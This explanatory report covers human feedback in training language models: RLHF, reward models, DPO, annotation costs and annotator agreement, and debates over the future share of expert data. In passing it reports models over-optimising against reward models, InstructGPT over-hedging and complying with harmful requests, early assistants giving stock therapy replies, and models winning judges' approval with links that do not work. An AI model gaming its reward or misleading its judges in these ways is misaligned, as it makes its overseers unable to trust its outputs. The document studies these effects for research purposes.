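# Human feedback in the training of frontier AI models, and whether its share will grow

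## Where human feedback enters the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies train them in several stages, and people play a different part in each. At some stages, people contribute only text they wrote years earlier for other purposes. At others, the developer pays people to write answers, or to read the model's answers and pick the better ones. The best-known way of using those picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people would probably prefer.

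Researchers disagree about whether human feedback will make up more or less of training in future. Part of the disagreement is about the facts, and part arises because they use "share" to mean different quantities.

### The stages, and what people do in each

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of web pages, books and code. At each point in the text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next token (a word or piece of a word) slightly more probable. In *Lecture 1* of a course on these methods, Nathan Lambert says the collection usually contains from 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. People wrote the web pages and books, but nobody judges the quality of the model's output at this stage.

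Pretraining produces a "base model", which does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of two models prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

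That further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write prompts and good answers to them, and the model trains to imitate the answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Meta's team stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The team had compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found, to its surprise, that the model's were often just as good, so it moved its annotators to comparing answers instead.

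Imitation has other limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good example answers are slow and expensive to produce, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer to copy. Most people can tell which of two poems is better, including many who couldn't write a good one.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score (the "reward"), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a prediction of what people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Current models go through several rounds of training that mix these methods.

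### RLHF step by step

**Sampling.** *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to this prompt, which differ because generation involves chance. One begins with the Apollo program culminating in a lunar landing in 1969. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely.

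A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. InstructGPT's contractors worked faster by ranking four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

**Fitting a reward model.** Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. So the developer takes a copy of the fine-tuned model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains this copy to predict the stored choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952:

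P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, and a single score means nothing by itself.

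The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second, and a larger loss produces a larger correction. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

A reward model is a rough guide to human preferences. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, Meta's helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* matched the annotator's choice 63% of the time. The match rate was 81% when the annotator rated one answer significantly better, and 55%, close to chance, when the annotator saw almost no difference.

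**Training against the reward model.** Now the people step back. InstructGPT's last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. For each prompt the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which keeps each update small) makes well-scored answers more likely. The goal has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × drift from the starting model

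The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting model, which is the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. It is the average, over the answers the new model produces, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.2 that has become 20 times likelier than it was at the start incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 0.9. An answer with a reward of 1.0 whose probability has not changed incurs no penalty, so it scores higher.

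Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained only on answers that resembled the starting model's, and its scores are accurate only for answers close to those. Without a penalty, training would push the language model towards unfamiliar answers that score highly but are bad, which researchers call over-optimisation. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied, since a model trained without it tends to give only a few high-scoring replies. The penalty limits both problems but does not remove them.

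Comparisons become less useful as a model changes. As Llama 2 improved, its answers became less like the ones annotators had judged, and a reward model trained on old answers can quickly lose accuracy on new ones. Meta therefore collected new comparisons on the latest version before each round of tuning, and went through five RLHF versions. A developer that relies on this method has to keep buying judgements for as long as it keeps improving the model.

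Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. The goal above has an exact solution, in which the best possible model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this equation shows that the reward of an answer equals β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss contains only the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can train directly on the stored pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and corrects most strongly where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. There is no reinforcement learning loop, and the model need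 not generate new answers during training. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost. The people who compare the answers do the same work with either method.

### How developers buy and collect preferences

Developers mostly buy comparisons from specialist firms, such as Scale AI, that recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on the instructions, a long document that sets out priorities and difficult cases. The early batches are mainly for calibration, and the buyer discards much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, but an inexperienced team may see no gain and still have to accept the remaining deliveries.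 Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a finished model.

A developer's preferences enter the data through the instructions it gives to labelers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote detailed guidance for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the final models. The researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects their preferences as well as the contractors'.

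The annotators' task varies between models. For Llama 2, they wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected over 1.4 million of these comparisons. A year later, annotators for the part of Llama 3 that handles images compared answers on a seven-point scale, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The answers came from a pool of models that changed every week, and annotators were invited to correct mistakes in the answer they had chosen. Corrections stayed optional because they improve quality but reduce volume.

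Annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found 72% agreement. In the latter project, using the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought only one label per comparison so that it could collect more comparisons. The InstructGPT team also usually bought one label, to save money. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) measured 78% agreement on which of two AI agents' responses was preferable in situations involving private information. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

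People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. They stuck with 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts in two larger public datasets. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one of the datasets, which covers harmful requests, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

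The effect of disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which averages out. Some is not error, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work showing that annotators can differ because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values, which a single averaged score hides. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators may also have had no opinion until someone asked for one. They accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are probably sound, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. The doubts are most serious for questions of value, such as what counts as harmful.

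Outsiders can check very little of this for the leading models. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, and Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. The chipmaker NVIDIA has come closest, with a series of datasets. In the latest, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five people judging each one. They report very high agreement (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they calculated it after discarding outlying labels and the comparisons with the widest disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how often people agree.

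AI companies have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including the sources of their human-made data and the instructions they give to the people who make it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies scored, but training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. This is why detailed figures on human feedback so often come from InstructGPT and Llama 2, which are now old models.

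### Human feedback and human input

"Human feedback" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and arguments about its future often switch between them. In the narrow sense, it means people's judgements of a model's own outputs (comparisons, scores, corrections and comments) that are used to train that model. The contractor who picks the better moon-landing answer gives feedback in this sense, and the Llama 3 annotator who corrects a mistake in the chosen answer does too. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button also gives feedback in this sense if the company trains on the click.

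Human input in the broad sense covers everything people make for training after pretraining. It includes all of the above, plus example answers, tasks, the tests that check them, rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer) and written principles for a model to follow. For example, a physicist who writes a hard problem with a known solution contributes input but no feedback if a program marks the model's attempts.

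Lambert observes in the lecture that much of what is still called RLHF now uses AI feedback, meaning a model's judgements in place of a person's. He writes in the textbook that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. The textbook lists the other main uses of paid human work today as writing prompts and working on tasks at the edge of what models can do. A company could therefore halve its purchases of human comparisons and still employ more people than before.

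### Four ways to measure a share

Even in the narrow sense, "the share of human feedback in training" could refer to at least four quantities.

*Compute* is the fraction of computing work that goes into training on human feedback. InstructGPT is one of the few models with published figures. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Reinforcement learning was therefore 1.6% of the total but 92% of post-training, so any figure for its share should specify which of the two it is measured against.

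*Number of signals* is the fraction of the judgements, scores and checks used in training that came from a person. Deciding what to count is difficult because a reward model fitted to 100,000 human choices may then score millions of answers, and those scores could reasonably be called either indirect human feedback or machine output. The example below counts only the original choices as human feedback.

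*Money* is the fraction of spending that pays for people's judgements. This fraction depends heavily on who those people are, because an hour of a doctor's time costs far more than an hour of a generalist's.

*Influence on behaviour* is how differently the finished model acts because of the feedback. InstructGPT is again instructive: annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, even though post-training had used so little compute. (That result reflects the example answers as well as the comparisons, so it measures something broader than feedback in the narrow sense.)

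A hypothetical company shows how much these can differ. In its first year, it pays generalists $10 each for 100,000 comparisons. In its second year, it adds a lot of training on mathematics and code that programs can check. It also replaces the generalists with doctors, lawyers and engineers, who supply 60,000 comparisons at $100 each. Its spending on computing rises from $1 million to $2 million while the price per unit halves, and its spending on creating tasks and tests rises from $2 million to $4 million.

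| Measure, within post-training | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent training on human feedback | 40 of 100 units (40%) | 40 of 400 units (10%) |
| Human comparisons among all signals | 100,000 of 1 million (10%) | 60,000 of 6 million (1%) |
| Payments for comparisons in the budget | $1 million of $4 million (25%) | $6 million of $12 million (50%) |
| Test prompts whose answers change noticeably if the company leaves the feedback out | 40% | 40% |

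Human feedback's share of compute fell to a quarter of its earlier level, and its share of the number of signals fell to a tenth. Its share of spending doubled, and its share of influence did not change. Human input in the broad sense, which also includes the tasks and tests, rose from 75% to 83% of spending.

The feedback's influence on the model's behavior is the measure that matters most to users, and it is the hardest to obtain. The company has to train the model twice, with and without the feedback, and the result depends on the prompts it uses to compare the two versions. Conversations about grief might show a large effect where algebra problems show none.

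## Why training on human feedback became central

In 2017, training on human feedback was a way to teach simulated robots to do backflips. By 2023, it was the usual last stage in training a leading chatbot. The researchers who developed it gave four main reasons for using it. It works for goals that nobody can write as a formula. People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. The model gets corrections on its own mistakes. Finally, the training cost little compared with pretraining. Experiments from those years support all four reasons, though some less firmly than the headline results suggest.

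### Goals that nobody can write as a formula

Before 2017, the score in reinforcement learning usually came from a formula, such as the one that counts points in a video game. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to score how well it has scrambled an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested whether a small number of human choices could replace the formula. Others had tried this on much simpler tasks.

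Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. They picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards while the contractors continued to judge new clips. The agent never received the true score, so the researchers could use that score to check how well the agent had done.

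On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agent made substantial progress on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

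All of these tasks already had a formula, however. The better evidence is a task that had none. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. (The researchers did the judging themselves in this case.)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task the model had to continue a passage from a book in a "positive and happy" way. Annotators picked the best of four continuations, and training on 5,000 of these choices worked about as well as training on 20,000. As an automatic alternative, the team trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then trained a second model on the classifier's scores. Annotators preferred the model trained on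 human choices 77% of the time. A likely reason is that the classifier was trained only on product reviews, and a favourable review is not much like a happy scene in a novel.

A bug in the same project showed what happens when the score is wrong. It flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that annotators would like least. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that any annotator should be able to stop a training run, much as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line.

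Summarisation did have a formula, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper, tested how often ROUGE agreed with annotators about which of two summaries was better. It agreed about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models that had only imitated human ones. When the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, which wrote better ones, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

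### Judging can be easier than demonstrating

A model that perfectly imitates people's answers is only as good as those people. Training on human comparisons between answers doesn't have this limit, as long as the judges can recognise answers better than their own.

The first apparent success was misleading. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original, in 71% of cases for Reddit and 98% for news. They skipped greetings and other preamble, so the researchers called each one a "smart copier". Even so, annotators liked their summaries less than those from a program that took the first three sentences.

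The researchers offered two explanations. First, they had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Of the 30 Reddit summaries they checked, 26 were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Second, they suspected that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers agreed with the annotators on fewer than half of the four-way choices, and with one another on about 60%.

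OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published a year later, put much of its effort into better labelling. The researchers gave annotators detailed instructions and regular comments on their work, and kept checking that the annotators' choices matched their own. They collected comparisons in large batches, because continuous collection had made it hard to catch poor work in time. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

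This time the model surpassed its demonstrators. Annotators preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and annotators gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the posters'.

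Part of the gain came from the model learning to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before. The posters' summaries were also fairly easy to beat, as they were a line or two that ordinary Reddit users had added to their own posts. The largest gap in the evidence is that the team could not afford to commission an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can train a model to write better summaries than the examples it started with, but not that they are a better use of money than better examples.

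In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) took on a harder task, training a general assistant. Crowdworkers held conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the team trained a 52-billion-parameter model on about 162,000 of these comparisons. When crowdworkers compared the model's replies with those in ideal conversations composed by professional writers, they preferred the model's about 57% of the time. The team advised caution about this result because many of the writers' questions were "softball questions" and few resembled things people would really need help with.

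### Learning from its own mistakes

Imitation training also treats every departure from the example text alike, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a synonym. The examples contain only other people's good answers, so they don't cover what the model should do after it makes a mistake of its own. With human feedback, people judge what the model itself wrote, including its mistakes.

Several teams tested whether judgements of a model's current behaviour are more useful for training than judgements of its earlier behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran a version in which all the comparisons came from the start of training, using an automatic stand-in for the human judges. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, annotators preferred the summaries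 of a model trained with fresh labels about two-thirds of the time over those of a model trained only on early labels. Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a text in a happy tone, probably because that task needed so little learning.

In the cleanest test, Bai and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One set covered only replies from the initial model. The other was an even mixture that included replies from improved versions, which the team had retrained and given back to crowdworkers roughly every week. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mixture. Since the two sets were the same size, the gain must have come from which replies people had judged.

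Fresh labels also guard against over-optimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an experiment that trained models harder and harder against one reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained the assistant against one and used the other as an independent check. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. They also found that better models are harder to judge. Their reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the initial model's replies, but only 67% of their choices between the latest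 versions' replies.

### A small cost beside pretraining

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent with human feedback on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Pretraining a large language model costs vastly more, so feedback training looked cheap by comparison. All of InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining.

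Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with worked examples. Reinforcement learning on the rankings produced better results than training on example answers alone. Since even the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, the researchers concluded that, at least for their customers' requests, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model.

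The researchers checked whether this result depended on the annotators' own tastes or on test prompts that suited InstructGPT. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Developers could also train more cheaply on existing academic datasets rewritten as instructions. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, and annotators preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and short questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Much of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from the first reason for using human feedback, which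 is that no formula could score most of what customers wanted.

The comparison of computing use leaves out people's time. Annotators spent thousands of hours making the 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Meta used 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* in 2023, about 250 times as many as Christiano and colleagues had used for an Atari game. The method still needed little computing, but developers who wanted better models were paying for far more human labour.

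Another possible drawback was damage to the model's other abilities, which researchers call an "alignment tax". InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still lagged on translation and on two reading tests. Bai and colleagues found that the damage depended on model size. Feedback training made their small models much worse at standard tests, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did as well as before on tests with them. Companies were building ever larger models, so this finding removed a reason not to use the method.

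### Limits the researchers reported

Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim to have trained a model on "human values". Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and for most of the project those customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. The researchers said no training process could satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

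Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the team first reviewed its data, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of it. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% against 41%), but it was no less biased on tests of stereotypes. It also usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful. When instructed to be as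 biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

Anthropic's team tried to deal with harmful requests by collecting two kinds of comparison. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply, to explore how bad its behaviour could get. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. The model also learned from the harm data what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Many early versions gave a stock response, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger proportion of ordinary requests for help partly fixed this. Meta also collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for Llama 2,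 because instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful and still be unsafe.

The most serious limit of human feedback is that judges miss some mistakes. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though a link takes only seconds to check. The researchers concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, training no longer penalises them properly, so they doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest.

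### The position in 2023

None of these limits slowed adoption. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and hinted, as Lambert notes, that it had used InstructGPT's recipe, which remained standard for a few years. Google had trained its earlier chatbot LaMDA on human ratings without reinforcement learning, but its sister company DeepMind used RLHF for the assistant Sparrow in 2022. By October 2023, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) listed ChatGPT and Google's Bard among the prominent models that combined supervised learning with RLHF. Anthropic used RLHF for Claude, and Meta used it for the chat version of Llama 2, which anyone could download.

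RLHF was less common outside the large companies. According to Lambert, open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna mostly relied on supervised fine-tuning in 2023, while others were still trying to reproduce the basics of RLHF. Some researchers doubted that it added much. *LIMA* (2023), which Lambert quotes, argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. The leading companies nevertheless kept paying for comparisons, and in 2023 RLHF was normally the last stage of training before they released a chatbot.

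## The case that its share will keep rising

By 2023, AI companies were buying hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, mostly from people without specialist training. Brendan Foody, who runs the data company Mercor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that around 2024 the companies began looking for software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers instead. Expert time is expensive. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for lawyers.

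Most people who expect this work to take a growing share of training have something to sell. Mercor and Surge AI sell data and tasks made by experts, and Mechanize sells programming tasks to the leading AI companies. Zhu and Kang reach a similar conclusion, without advertising any product, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimate that human data already costs more than the computing for final training runs and expect the gap to widen.

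The sellers of human data state their view confidently. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Foody (2025) wrote, "We will never escape the era of data." In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. These companies use "human data" to mean almost anything experts produce for training, so their case is mainly about human input in the broad sense.

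### Work that no program can check

In mathematics and much of programming, a program can score the model's attempts, and models have improved very quickly. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told the newsletter Every (2026) that when his company and OpenAI built a test of school mathematics, the GPT models of the time scored barely 20%. By the interview in June 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

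No program can tell whether a legal memo is sound or a slide deck is persuasive, so someone has to decide what counts as good. Foody argues that the model being trained can't do this because it has trouble spotting its own mistakes, and that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains." If Anthropic's model Fable wrote the criteria for grading its own work, he says, it might get half of them right, which is too unreliable for training.

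If Foody is right, progress makes training more dependent on experts, because models master the checkable skills first and what remains is harder to judge. Tasks also become less useful as models learn to solve them. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and another thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Replacement tasks take longer to make. Foody expects training to move from tasks that take a person up to ten hours to tasks that take 100 or even 1,000. Paying an expert $150 an hour to work through a 100-hour task once, to confirm that it can be done, costs $15,000.

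Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much work is left to cover with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. It uses a US Department of Labor list that divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor's researchers chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each test question to the tasks it resembled. They counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, were covered, and only 208 occupations had even one covered task. These included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

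The map is a poor guide to how much expert data AI companies still need. Mercor left out tests that models have already mastered and limited the number of tests per group of occupations. It acknowledges that a list of 29 tests makes coverage look lower than it is, by an unknown amount. The Department of Labor's list covers the whole workforce, including many physical jobs that a language model couldn't do, however well it was trained. The map also counts benchmarks, most of them public, while AI companies train largely on private tasks.

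Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with high total wages. They cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but almost none that court clerks do, although AI could affect both jobs about equally. If AI companies also favor these occupations when they buy training data, they may never pay to fill many of the gaps.

Mercor also estimates that the leading AI companies have only 2% to 5% of the data they need, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Taken literally, that means their stock of data must grow 20- to 50-fold. But the article doesn't explain how Mercor reached the figure or what "need" means, and Mercor would supply much of the missing data. Even if the figure is right, the human share of training would rise only if spending on data grew faster than spending on everything else.

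The sellers' own experiments also cast doubt on whether each occupation needs its own data. Chen says that Surge trained a model to find and update information in office documents, with no access to coding, and its coding improved a lot. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model (one that anyone can download and modify), on 1,800 professional tasks. Its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and Foody says it also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. If skills transfer this well, AI companies can skip collecting data for many occupations and still get models that do the work.

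Foody's argument also depends on a supply of people who judge better than the model, because an expert whom the model has overtaken can no longer tell it where it went wrong. Chen doubts that this supply will last. He thinks AI could win a Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize within five years, and may soon be able to do everything people can.

Models may continue to need human feedback on taste. Surge found that some models put a metaphor in every sentence of their fiction. Chen blames scoring systems that reward elaborate imagery, and public leaderboards where people vote after reading for two seconds. Careful readers could correct this with human feedback in the narrow sense. Even a model that outperformed every novelist would need some way to learn what readers enjoy. That need is a stronger reason to expect a lasting role for feedback than the shortage of legal or medical data, though it concerns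 a smaller part of what AI companies now buy.

### Expensive computing, cheap tasks

Mechanize's argument starts from the cost of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that data and computing are complements, so a company that spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of its money. They compare training on cheap tasks to fitting a Ferrari with cheap tyres.

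In August 2025, a model typically produced about 100,000 tokens in one attempt at a difficult training task. Erdil and colleagues expected this to reach 500,000 within a year, in line with a trend that Epoch AI had measured. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged for output from its model Grok 4. They also assumed that a company would use each task in five training runs before retiring it, with 64 attempts per run because the training algorithm learns by comparing attempts.

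| | August 2025 | Expected a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Computing cost per attempt | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost per run (64 attempts) | $96 | $480 |
| Cost over five runs | $480 | $2,400 |

A company that spends $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to save money by buying a $100 task, because a bad task would waste the computing. Erdil and colleagues therefore thought that paying much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient, and they expected the sensible price to reach a few thousand dollars within a year.

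The result depends heavily on the price of tokens. Erdil and colleagues used the retail price because a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. But the retail price includes a profit margin, and the company loses the full retail price only if customers are waiting to buy that output. A commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the computing for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000. The commenter agreed with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thought it overstated future spending on the average environment (the simulated workplace or program in which the model attempts its tasks) by a factor of ten or more. Mercor's run on GLM 4.7 used about $500,000 of computing for 1,800 tasks, or about $278 each.

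Even if the numbers are right, they don't imply a rising share. Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on data and computing will rise in proportion to each other. Suppose a company spends $2,000 to buy a task and $2,400 on computing to train on it. The task is 45% of the total, and it remains 45% if both amounts grow tenfold.

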